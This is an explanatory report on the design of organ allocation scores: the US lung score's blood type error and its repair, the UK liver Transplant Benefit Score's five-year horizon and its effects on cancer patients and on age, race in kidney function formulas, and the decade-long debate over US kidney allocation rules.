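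Checking transplants by blood type earlier might have revealed the problem in May. *Lung Continuous Distribution* (Weiss and Weibel, 2024) gives monthly counts showing that type O patients received 46% of transplants in the two months to 26 February, before the new score took effect, but 33% (85 of 256) in the month to 26 April. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The committee seems to have drawn a similar lesson, because after the repair it asked for monthly checks instead of waiting three months again.

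### Eleven weeks to repair

Doctors could request exceptions for individual type O patients in the meantime. But the head of the lung review board said the board couldn't handle the volume of requests, and that patients at hospitals unaware of the option would be disadvantaged (OPTN). By mid-August only 16 patients had received an exception for being biologically hard to match.

The committee also had to decide whether to wait about four weeks for an update to the registry's simulator. Instead, it accepted results that the MIT team could provide at once from a 2015 version with the blood type check added, and supplemented them with a re-ranking of actual match runs since March.

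At the end of August, some committee members worried that patients might die before the change. Another warned that hasty changes without solid data or public comment would set a dangerous precedent, according to OPTN minutes. A week later, the committee saw data showing that fewer type O patients were dying or becoming too ill for a transplant than before March, and it kept to its timetable (OPTN). The network's executive committee had already ruled out emergency action because it classed the problem as access rather than patient safety (OPTN (2023)). That distinction is hard to maintain when patients may die without a transplant, though the data on deaths gave it some support.

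### The new scale

If the committee had kept the old scale, it would have had to raise the weight on blood type to about 55 to give type O patients 5 points. In tests of weights between 0 and 20, changing the scale generally helped type O patients more than raising the weight did, without increasing deaths overall (OPTN).

The new calculation first divides each share of ruled-out donors by the largest one, 0.5002, so that type O gets a value of 1. It then applies a gentler curve to the result, y, and multiplies by 5:

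rating = (25^y − 1) / 24

| Blood type | y | New rating | New points | Old points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.000 | 0.455 |
| B | 0.765 | 0.448 | 2.238 | 0.244 |
| A | 0.279 | 0.061 | 0.303 | 0.046 |
| AB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The division mattered more than the gentler curve for type O patients, who would have received only 0.834 points with the curve alone. The curve mattered more for type B patients, who would have received 1.62 points on the old curve after the division, and 3.83 on a straight line.

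The committee rejected the straight line mainly because of travel. By its estimates, the median distance between donor and recipient would rise from 359 nautical miles to 467 with the straight line and to 409 with the gentler curve. One member worried about small hospitals already struggling with long trips, while another said fairness to type O patients mattered more than distance (OPTN). All the members present voted for the gentler curve.

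The change abandoned the principle behind the original scale. A patient whose antibodies rule out half of donors still gets about 0.455 points, but one whose blood type rules out half now gets 5. Treating them differently may be justified, because type O patients compete with patients of every blood type for the only lungs they can use. But the formula uses the share of donors ruled out, which doesn't measure competition, so it can't be used to judge whether 5 points is the right amount.

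The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) warned that giving type O patients 5 points might overcorrect and effectively end the use of type O lungs for other patients. Public commenters pointed out that 95% of patients got no more than 2.265 points for urgency. Urgency has a stated weight of 25, five times that of blood type, yet a typical type O patient would now get far more points for blood type than for urgency. The committee replied that its modelling supported the new scale and that monitoring would show whether it had overcorrected (OPTN). The change took effect on 27 September.

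### What the repair achieved

Type O patients received 357 transplants in the three months after the change, up from 320 in the three months before it, which the network announced as an 11.6% increase (OPTN). This is weak evidence that the change helped, because type O transplants had already been rising, from 276 in the first three months of the new score to 320 by the summer. Some of that earlier rise may have come from exceptions or from an increase in type O donors.

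Weiss and Weibel's figures on where the lungs went are more convincing. The share of type O lungs going to type O patients rose from 76.6% just before the change to 88.8% just after it, slightly above the 86.4% under the old rules. Patients with other blood types still received the remaining 11%, although ISHLT had feared the change would end such transplants. The median distance for all transplants rose from 379 to 417 nautical miles, close to what the committee had expected.

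*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) followed adults on the waiting list for about six and a half months on either side of the change. It compared transplant rates after adjusting for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital. The rate for type O patients rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%). The rates for other blood types didn't change significantly.

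They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start, with the same total number of transplants:

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths or removals for illness |
|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| AB | about 0 | 0 |

By this estimate, the faulty scale shifted four or five deaths from type A and B patients to type O patients without increasing the total. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because it assumes that the score change, rather than changes in the donors, caused the differences they found. They all worked for the registry that had run the faulty simulation, though their results are unfavorable to it.

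Deaths also don't account for all of the harm. Type O transplants roughly halved at the University of Maryland's lung programme, and its medical director told the Chicago Tribune that patients who get sicker while waiting don't recover as well afterwards (*Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients*, 2024).

How many transplants type O patients lost depends on the comparison. They received 646 in the six months before the new score and 601 in the six months after, a fall of 45 (OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy*). If their transplants had grown by 11.2%, as transplants did overall, they would have received about 718, or 117 more. A University of Colorado team put the loss at 138, according to the Tribune. Lyden and colleagues' figure of 57.8 is lower than the last two estimates partly because it compares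 the faulty score with the corrected one, under which type O patients are still at a disadvantage.

After the repair, type O patients received transplants at about half the rate that otherwise similar type A patients had before it. Lyden and colleagues note that the score was never designed to equalise these rates, since it gives up to 50 points for urgency and expected survival. The repair also reduced taller patients' advantage. Before it, a patient 175 centimetres tall received a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of a similar patient 160 centimetres tall, and afterwards at 1.42 times the rate. Nobody had changed the points for height, but in a composite score, changing how one attribute is scored can alter how much the others matter. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic have since proposed scoring blood type and height together, based on the expected supply of lungs for each combination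 (MLO's *Proposed scoring system may enhance equity in organ transplantation*).

### The dispute over disclosure

In January 2024, the leaders of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that the network had "buried" the modelling error in the middle of its six-month report, where it was "hidden in plain sight". They asked for a supplementary report on how many patients the error had affected. The network replied that its monitoring had worked as intended and that it had informed the people concerned. It would not release its analysis of the causes, because it keeps such analyses confidential so that participants will speak openly (Chicago Tribune).

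On 24 August 2023, six weeks after the committee first saw the decline, the network published a proposal to change the points and explained in it what was wrong with the simulation. That day it also alerted lung programmes, patient groups and professional societies, including the surgeons' society (OPTN).

But the surgeons were right that the error was easy to miss. The proposal's summary mentions the simulation's optimistic forecast and the fall in type O transplants, but not the error, which first appears on page 10. The network's announcement of the six-month results had a headline about rising transplants. The network also told the Tribune that nobody could accurately predict how many patients would have received a transplant under a different policy. Nobody could give an exact number, but about six months later researchers at the network's own statistical registry published an estimate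 with a margin of error.

The curve and the simulation error together caused the original harm, which better disclosure after July would not have prevented. The curve gave type O patients too few points, and a correct simulation would probably have revealed this before the launch. With a more suitable curve, the simulation error might have done type O patients little harm, but it would still have made the forecasts for every blood type unreliable.

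### The 2026 change

Blood type now counts for slightly less again. The board's emergency change, in effect since 7 May 2026, raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 and cut all the others in proportion, including blood type's, from 5 to 4.7222 (OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*). Type O patients keep their standing relative to more urgent patients, because both lose points at the same rate, but they are more likely to lose out to patients who live closer to the donor.

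ISHLT (2026) strongly opposes the change and says the network put it into effect before completing the modelling the lung committee had requested. It warns that the change could harm type O patients, among others. A modelling study reported by the trade magazine RT also found that type O patients would lose priority. In 2023, the network decided that the fall in type O transplants did not qualify for emergency action.

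## Value judgements inside outcome predictions: the UK liver score and race in kidney tests

Since March 2018, the UK has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to the adult whom a formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, predicts will gain the most life from that particular liver. Statisticians estimated the formula's numbers, including those for age and cancer, from the records of past patients, so it has no weights of the kind the US lung committee argued over. People still decided what to predict, how many years ahead to look and whose records to use, and those decisions moved livers from some groups of patients to others.

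### Need, utility or benefit

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) traces the score to a working group set up in November 2013. The group's task was to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit.

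The British Liver Trust, a charity, has explained the alternatives to patients. Ranking by need puts the sickest first, while ranking by utility, in the narrow sense used here, favours those with the best outlook after a transplant. Ranking by benefit combines the two by estimating how much difference the transplant would make. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in simulations, this method reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. That is unsurprising, because only ranking by benefit involves predicting both parts of what the group had been told to maximise.

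Waiting time doesn't affect most patients' priority, because it doesn't help to achieve any of the three goals. The exception is people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, which can ruin a life without making death likely. A score based on survival would rarely give them priority. So for each liver that reaches this stage, the software randomly uses either the benefit ranking, with a 90% chance, or a separate list ordered by waiting time, with a 10% chance. The 10% is based on these patients' share of new registrations, because a survival model couldn't provide that figure.

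### Two forecasts and a subtraction

The score for a patient and a donated liver is

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both forecasts cover only the next five years, or 1,825 days. If S(t) is the probability that the patient is still alive on day t, then

expected days = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(1825)

Someone certain to live for five years gets 1,825 days. Someone with an even chance of dying tomorrow or living for all five years gets about 912.

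The current version uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and type of disease, and six about the donor. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), statisticians based the original forecasts of survival without a transplant on 4,827 adults who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012. They based the original forecasts of survival after a transplant on 3,484 transplants from the same years.

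Survival without a transplant comes from a Cox model, a standard tool in medical statistics. It starts with the survival curve of a reference patient, S₀(t), and works out how many times higher or lower another patient's risk of death is at any moment. If that ratio is h, the patient's own curve is

S(t) = S₀(t)^h

If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year, someone at twice the risk has a 64% chance (0.8²).

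Survival without a transplant is the hard part to predict, because most people on the list get one. Before 2018, hospitals generally gave livers to their sickest patients, who therefore left the waiting-list data just when they were most likely to die. Counting them only as survivors up to that day would make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list. Such corrections can't do much for the last three years of the five-year forecast, because few people are still waiting after two years, which leaves little direct evidence about survival without a transplant beyond that point.

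### Counting only five years

Suppose a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old are equally ill according to their blood tests. The 30-year-old would live for three years without a transplant and 33 with one. The 60-year-old would live for one year without a transplant and 16 with one. These figures are invented, and real forecasts are probabilities rather than fixed dates of death. The table shows how each patient's gain depends on the number of years the score counts.

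| Years counted | 30-year-old's gain | 60-year-old's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | **4** |
| 10 | 7 | **9** |
| 20 | **17** | 15 |
| No limit | **30** | 15 |

The five-year limit leaves out 28 of the 30 years that the younger patient would gain. The 60-year-old scores twice as high and ranks first, even though the 30-year-old would gain twice as many years of life from the transplant.

Counting ten years wouldn't change the order. Both patients would live longer than that with a transplant, so their scores would still differ only because the 30-year-old can survive two years longer without one. In this example, the younger patient comes first only if the score counts more than 18 years.

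Seven patient groups criticised the five-year limit in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accept that it was set because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began, but say that it underestimates the benefit to younger people and that more data are now available. They are right that it underestimates this benefit. Although the limit was set for lack of data, it affects the ranking in the same way as a decision to give no value to life after the fifth year.

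It's less clear that a longer forecast would put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who had received a liver with people who hadn't, over a much longer period. Transplants added 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. The youngest gained less than people in their fifties and sixties because they also lived longer without a transplant. The method still counts only a limited period, so it probably misses some of the benefit to young adults. People who get transplants also differ from those who don't in ways that grouping by age doesn't account for. On these figures, though, adding a few years to the forecast might help patients in their thirties and forties more than those in their twenties.

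### How cancer came to look protective

Some patients need a new liver because they have a tumour in their own, usually on top of long-standing liver disease. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, took simulated patients with liver disease, gave them cancer as well and recalculated their scores. Adding cancer lowered their chance of being offered a liver. The model predicted that patients would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer, by a factor of about 2.1 for a small tumour and 1.5 for a large one.

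In the first three years of the scheme, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. They were also 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

A likely explanation is that the statisticians had fitted separate models for people with and without cancer. People who join the list because of a tumour often have a liver that still works fairly well. In the data behind the score, their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21, compared with 57 for everyone else. The cancer model was also fitted to only 660 complete records. When Attia and colleagues added a tumour to a patient with a failing liver, they moved that patient from a model based on very ill people to one based on healthier people.

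NHS Blood and Transplant already knew that cancer patients were getting few offers. In 2019 it had agreed to set up a working group to update the forecasts, and the group found a second problem. The model included each patient's registration year because survival on the list had changed over time. The data did not include the years in which new patients registered. The original version treated these patients as if they had registered in the earliest year available, which was 2006, or 2009 for those with cancer.

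NHS Blood and Transplant (2021) tested the effect of this choice by re-running one year of allocation, with 1,194 patients and 559 donors, under 14 versions of the score. Here are four of them:

| Version | Year assigned to new patients | Died or became too ill | Livers with a cancer patient ranked first | Total patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Earliest | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Newer waiting-list data | Earliest | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
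| Newer waiting-list data | Latest | 45 | 21% | 3,740 |
| Recommended | Latest group of years | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The second and third versions use the same patients' records and differ only in the year assigned to new patients. Changing that year raised the share of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first from 3% to 21%.

Cancer patients made up 21% of the simulated waiting list. The working group ruled out versions of the model that put them first for less than 10% or more than 21% of livers. It also replaced the survival curves in the data with curves based on published research, because the original curves didn't match clinical experience. These were sensible ways to repair a model that gave implausible results, but the group was also choosing a model to fit its view of roughly how many livers cancer patients should get.

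In the simulation, the recommended version gave about 200 fewer patient-years than the original, a drop of 5%, and one fewer death. NHS Blood and Transplant says the change gives cancer patients more equitable access, which may well be true. If the simulation is right, the change also reduced total survival, which the scheme was meant to maximise.

### Younger and older patients

The same update was expected to move livers towards older people, who are more likely to have liver cancer. In the simulated year, the list had almost equal numbers of patients under 50 (391) and over 60 (394). Patients under 50 actually received 163 livers that year, and those aged 60 or over received 213. In the simulation of the recommended version, they received 135 and 252 respectively. The working group acknowledged this shift but still recommended the version.

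Attia's group went on to study the effect of age directly. They used the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom doctors in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002 and who were ill enough to join the list, and supplemented them with synthetic data. Patients aged 25 to 49 and those aged 60 or over were equally ill on three standard severity scores, but the Transplant Benefit Score treated them very differently:

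| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The five-year limit explains the middle row. Most people in both groups live for most of the five years after a transplant, so the score barely reflects the decades the younger group has ahead. The top row therefore determines the ranking. The model predicts that older patients will die much sooner without a transplant than younger ones whose blood tests are just as bad.

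Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get a liver offer before they were ill enough to join the list under the usual rules, while many younger patients had to become severely ill to score that high. The US and continental European scores that the researchers used for comparison didn't favour any age group.

The top row may be partly wrong. It relies on little data about long waits, and on records from a time when doctors chose who got a liver. If doctors tended to give young patients a transplant as soon as they deteriorated, few young people would have died on the list, and waiting would look safer for them than it is. The statisticians corrected for early transplants, but they could account only for recorded facts.

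Younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to BBC figures reported in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. That may be true of some individuals, but it isn't true of the age group as a whole. In the Edinburgh modelling, younger patients could reach the front of the queue if they were ill enough, and people under 50 received 29% of the livers in the year NHS Blood and Transplant simulated.

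Narayanan and colleagues also draw on a November 2023 Financial Times investigation into the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She learned of the score by accident, and her liver doctors couldn't explain the basics of how it worked. A patient in that position can hardly dispute a five-year limit or a reference year.

### The case for the score

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who built the score, compare three ways of ranking patients: by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by the difference between the two. When they tested these on patients whose records hadn't been used to build the models, ranking by the difference gave the best combined result for deaths and years of life. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients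 lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant didn't get worse. Even Narayanan and colleagues, in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, accept that the algorithm saves more lives than the system it replaced.

It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the score. Before 2018, livers went first to hospitals in the donor's region, and each hospital chose among its own patients. The scheme introduced a national list at the same time as the score, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

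The early gains have also been uneven. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The yearly figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the score may not have caused the worst figure. Survival in the first year after a transplant hasn't changed significantly.

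There is also a moral argument for how the score treats age. After the score was introduced, death rates on the waiting list became roughly equal across age groups. If a 65-year-old is more likely to die than a 35-year-old with the same blood tests, treating them alike leaves the older patient in more danger. Anyone who thinks all patients on the list have an equal claim not to die waiting should want the older patient to get a liver sooner.

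This is a respectable view of fairness, but the score was built for other aims. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states them as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the list. Equal death rates were a by-product, and they don't measure how much life each person who dies loses or what people go through while they wait. One patient in the joint statement waited more than three years, became too ill to work and lost their social life and income, all before turning 40. The death rate reflects none of this because the patient survived to have a transplant.

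When journalists asked about the longer waits, NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. Saving the most lives is a different goal from gaining the most years of life, but a five-year limit makes the two look more similar than they are. Over five years, saving a 30-year-old from immediate death counts for about the same as saving a 60-year-old.

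People who had sat on the working group that updated the score have been on both sides of the dispute. *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), a letter in *The Lancet* from liver specialists in Leeds and London, answered the critics, who replied in the same issue. Of the former working group members, Varuna Aluvihare signed the specialists' letter and Ian Rowe was one of the critics.

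### What has changed since

The updated forecasts took effect on 4 October 2022, five months before Attia and colleagues published their findings on cancer. On 23 May 2023, after discussion in two of its committees, NHS Blood and Transplant stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital. This decision also overrode the statistics, because being in hospital was a significant predictor of survival in the model.

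A full review of the scheme began in 2024. Its draft recommendations, as described in PSC Support's *NLOS*, went well beyond new estimates. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. According to its response of 29 September 2025, the draft proposed:

- a score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond the standard severity score;
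- no longer using age as an unadjusted variable;
- extra points for patients with certain diagnoses;
- an appeals process;
- a calculator that would let people work out a patient's priority.

A score based on need would remove the subtraction, so its designers would not have to decide how many years after a transplant to count. They would still have to predict who is likely to die without a transplant, and age helps to predict that. Removing age may make the forecast worse for older patients, while keeping it may mean that younger patients go on waiting longer. PSC Support and the review agree that nobody yet has a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

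PSC Support also asked that hospitals keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, at least until the new system had been shown to work. The score doesn't cover these livers, which accounted for about a quarter of transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Hospitals can give them to any suitable patient, and the charity calls them a lifeline for people whom the score disadvantages. It also worried about delays, because some changes to the scheme had still not been made more than five years after NHS Blood and Transplant's advisers agreed them.

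The review was complete by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it. One of the score's most prominent critics therefore has a large part in repairing or replacing it. Separately, NHS Blood and Transplant is sponsoring a three-year study of whether income, ethnicity, age and sex affect who gets onto the waiting list, according to the Health Research Authority's *Equity of access to liver transplantation in the UK*.

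### Race in the kidney function formula

In the US, a prediction that was never designed for allocation delayed the start of thousands of Black patients' waiting time for a kidney. Adults can start to build up waiting time when they begin dialysis or when their kidney function falls to 20 or below, on a scale where healthy young adults score around 100. Measuring kidney function directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. For years, most laboratories also used race. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

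The adjustment came from research data in which Black participants had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured kidney function. Including race therefore made the formula fit the data better. Researchers often attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, but the evidence for that was weak.

Suppose a Black patient's result is 18 before the adjustment. Multiplying by 1.159 gives 20.9, which is above the qualifying limit of 20. A non-Black patient of the same age and sex with an identical blood test would start to build up waiting time that day. The Black patient would have to wait until the unadjusted result fell below about 17.3. If kidney function declined by 1.5 points a year, the unadjusted result would take nearly two years to fall that far from 20. Since the US system ranks kidney candidates mainly by waiting time, the delay would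 keep the patient lower in the ranking until they received an offer.

PBS's *How Algorithms Decide Who Gets a Kidney* summarizes the objection that clinical formulas are meant to be more accurate, but including race in them can worsen inequality. An average difference between groups is weak evidence about an individual, and race is a social category that patients or clinic staff record in different ways. A person with one Black parent could qualify or not depending on which race was recorded.

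After race was dropped from the formula, the typical error changed direction for Black patients and grew for everyone else. In 2021, Lesley Inker and colleagues published the replacement and compared both formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The old formula overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 points in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by a median of 3.6 points in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others.

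Statistical accuracy alone couldn't settle which formula to use, because the harm each error does depends on how doctors use the result. An overestimate of kidney function can delay a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. An underestimate can lead a doctor to prescribe too low a dose of a drug. A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology weighed these effects and recommended the formula without race in 2021.

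### Giving back lost waiting time

In 2022, the OPTN banned hospitals from using race-based estimates to decide when a patient's waiting time began. That helped new patients but did not correct late start dates for those already on the list. That December, the board approved a remedy, which took effect on 5 January 2023. Hospitals had a year to tell their kidney patients about the change, find Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the race adjustment, and apply for earlier start dates for them.

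By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had regained waiting time, two years on average, according to UNOS figures reported by the Associated Press. More than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant.

The correction was possible because waiting time is counted from a date, and old blood tests could show what that date should have been. It still depended on hospitals finding those tests, and it came too late for patients who had died. It also couldn't identify people whose doctors had never referred them because their kidneys looked healthier than they were. The correction had to take race into account because the formula had caused the delay by doing so. And because it created no more kidneys, moving some patients up made others wait longer, including people who had done nothing wrong and whom the formula hadn't penalised.

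In April 2023, while hospitals were still reviewing their waiting lists, Anthony Randall, a Black patient who had waited more than five years for a kidney, sued UNOS and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. His lawsuit, filed in federal court as a proposed class action, alleged that the adjustment had discriminated against him and other Black patients by understating how ill they were. Correcting their start dates could move such patients up the list but not compensate them for extra years on dialysis.

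## The ten-year public debate over the US kidney rules

Waiting time gradually became the main factor in ranking US kidney patients. The original rules favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. As better drugs made close matching less important, OPTN cut the points for it, according to its *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012).

Under the old rules, a kidney likely to last for decades could go to someone with a few years to live, while a young patient could get one that would soon fail and then have to rejoin the list. In *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, the committee's chair, Friedewald (2013), told the network's board that these rules did not "accomplish any goal other than transplanting the candidate waiting the longest".

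The board ordered a review in 2003. The new rules took effect on 4 December 2014, after public hearings, two national forums, more than 50 simulations and several abandoned designs.

### Ranking patients by years of life gained

The committee's first idea was to give each kidney to the patient who would gain the most life from it. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) defines this gain, called life years from transplant (LYFT), as

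LYFT = expected survival with this kidney − expected survival on dialysis

Each year on dialysis counts as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a lower quality of life on it. In the document's example, which leaves out that adjustment, a 55-year-old with diabetes can expect to live 4.0 years on dialysis and 7.6 with a transplant, a gain of 3.6. If a 30-year-old could expect 12 years on dialysis and 25 with the same kidney, a gain of 13, the younger patient would come first, however long the older one had waited.

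The UK liver score counts only the first five years of survival after a transplant, but LYFT had no limit. The committee tried limits of 10 to 30 years and found that, as with livers, the choice of limit changed who came first. Because kidney recipients tend to live a long time, it rejected every limit, so young patients got credit for every extra decade.

In February 2007, the committee asked for feedback on a version that ranked patients for most kidneys primarily by LYFT. Patients wanted a way to gain priority over time. Some people warned that candidates with low scores might lose hope and even stop dialysis. The 2008 version therefore mixed LYFT with years on dialysis, in proportions that depended on the quality of the kidney. With d running from 0 for the best kidneys to 1 for the worst, and leaving out points for antibodies, the formula was

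score = 0.8 × (1 − d) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × d) × years on dialysis

If the 30-year-old has been on dialysis for two years and the 55-year-old for eight, they score as follows:

| Kidney | Weight on LYFT | Weight on dialysis time | 30-year-old | 55-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best (d = 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | **10.8** | 4.5 |
| Middling (d = 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.6 | **6.4** | 6.2 |
| Worst (d = 1) | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | **8.0** |

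The older patient would now get some kidneys before the younger one, but would need almost 40 years on dialysis to rank equally for one of the best kidneys. In simulations, the share of transplants going to people aged 18 to 34 rose from 12.9% to 21.6%. The share for those aged 50 to 64 fell from 37.8% to 29.5%, and for those over 65 from 12.2% to 8.5%.

### Why the committee dropped it

David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* presents these ten years as an example of a community building a life-and-death algorithm relatively openly. Robinson trained as a lawyer and co-founded a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights. In *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, an interview with his publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, he says that maximising life-years was popular with doctors, but that people at public meetings rejected it as unfair. It would have shut out many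 older patients, and he argues that it would also have penalised people, including many Black patients, for having lacked good medical care.

The racial objection is stronger against a pure ranking by years of life gained than against the 2008 version. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* cites US evidence that an algorithm based only on efficiency would give African American patients lower priority, because their transplants are more likely to fail. But the 2008 score also counted time on dialysis, and in the simulation African Americans' share of transplants rose from 32.5% to 37.7%.

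The official record gives more practical reasons for abandoning LYFT. OPTN said in 2012 that people found it too complicated and that a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next. Hospitals keep medical tests up to date mainly for patients near the top of the list, and they said they couldn't do so for everyone. The fairness and practical explanations are probably both right. Concerns about fairness had already forced the committee to add dialysis time by 2008, and the hospitals' objections helped end what remained of the proposal.

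### Age matching and the law

People at a forum in St Louis in January 2009 suggested a simpler approach, matching patients and donors by age. The committee published a version of this idea in February 2011. The best 20% of kidneys would go to the patients with the longest expected survival. For the other 80%, according to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Update*, patients within 15 years of the donor's age would come first.

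*Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal*, an editorial in the medical trade publication MDedge, called this much better than LYFT but noted that it still moved transplants from older patients to younger ones. One patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, objected that the proposal penalised healthy habits. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), this patient had looked after their kidneys for years and would now rank lower because they needed a transplant later in life.

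Federal officials settled the matter in August 2011 by warning that age matching might be illegal. Friedewald said the objection came from the Department of Justice, according to KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*. The relevant law, the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, applies to programmes that receive federal money. Its main exception, Eidelson (2013) explains in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, lets a programme use age as a stand-in for another characteristic that it needs to know to operate normally but can't practically measure.

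A health department representative told the committee that age could stay in a forecast of survival because it was a proxy for conditions, such as heart disease, that the network's data didn't cover. Matching by age alone couldn't be defended this way, and the committee dropped it.

Eidelson thought the survival forecast was probably but not certainly lawful. Government guidance says a medical school can't reject applicants over 35 just because younger graduates would practise for longer, and giving kidneys to people who will use them for longer rests on similar reasoning. But he argues that the kidney case is different because federal rules explicitly tell the transplant network to make the best use of organs and avoid wasting them.

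He also thought the legal test did not address what upset people. The test is whether age is a good enough proxy. Many critics objected that favouring the young treats older people as worth less, and a more accurate forecast would not resolve that objection.

### The compromise

The 2012 proposal kept the survival forecast and dropped age matching. It grades each kidney on ten facts about the donor, and estimates each adult's survival after a transplant from their age, years on dialysis, diabetes status and any previous transplant. The best 20% of kidneys are offered first to patients who are nearly impossible to match, previous living donors and local children, then to the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival, and then to other adults.

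Age is only one of the four facts, and Friedewald assured the board that it was "not the sole determinant" of priority. A 25-year-old with diabetes ranks behind a healthy 40-year-old. But his own figures show how much age counts:

| Age | Share of candidates in the favoured 20% |
|---|---|
| 18–25 | 96.7% |
| 26–35 | 80.6% |
| 36–45 | 43.8% |
| 46–55 | 10.1% |
| 56 and over | 0.0% |

For people over 55, who made up about 46% of adults on the list, the effect was much the same as that of an age limit. The forecast also isn't very precise, correctly picking which of two recipients will live longer about 69% of the time. The committee replied that a model using all the available data would be right only about 71% of the time, and that the score just had to divide the list into two groups.

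For the other 80% of kidneys, waiting time still counts most, at one point a year. The wait now counts from the first day of dialysis if that came before the patient joined the list. This helps patients who were referred late, who are disproportionately from ethnic minorities. Eight commenters opposed the change, and others wanted a cap on the credit or worried that doctors would have less reason to refer patients early. The committee rejected a cap because it would have hurt minority patients most.

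The rules also changed for sensitised patients, whose antibodies rule out many donors. Patients without such antibodies had been getting about 17 compatible offers a year. Those whose antibodies ruled out practically every donor got one about every 11 years, even though the old rules gave them four extra points. The new scale gives 0.08 points to someone who can't use 20% of donors and 202 points, equivalent to 202 years of waiting, to someone who can't use 100%. This last group also gets priority nationwide, because the extra points don't help if there is no compatible donor nearby.

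Friedewald showed the board what each design would have achieved in simulation:

| Design | Life-years gained per year | Share of transplants going to over-50s |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching plus survival matching for the best kidneys | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Survival matching for the best kidneys (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

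The compromise gave up two-thirds of the gain expected from LYFT so that transplants would stay available to older people. The legal objection to age matching also turned out to help older people, because their share of transplants was higher without age matching.

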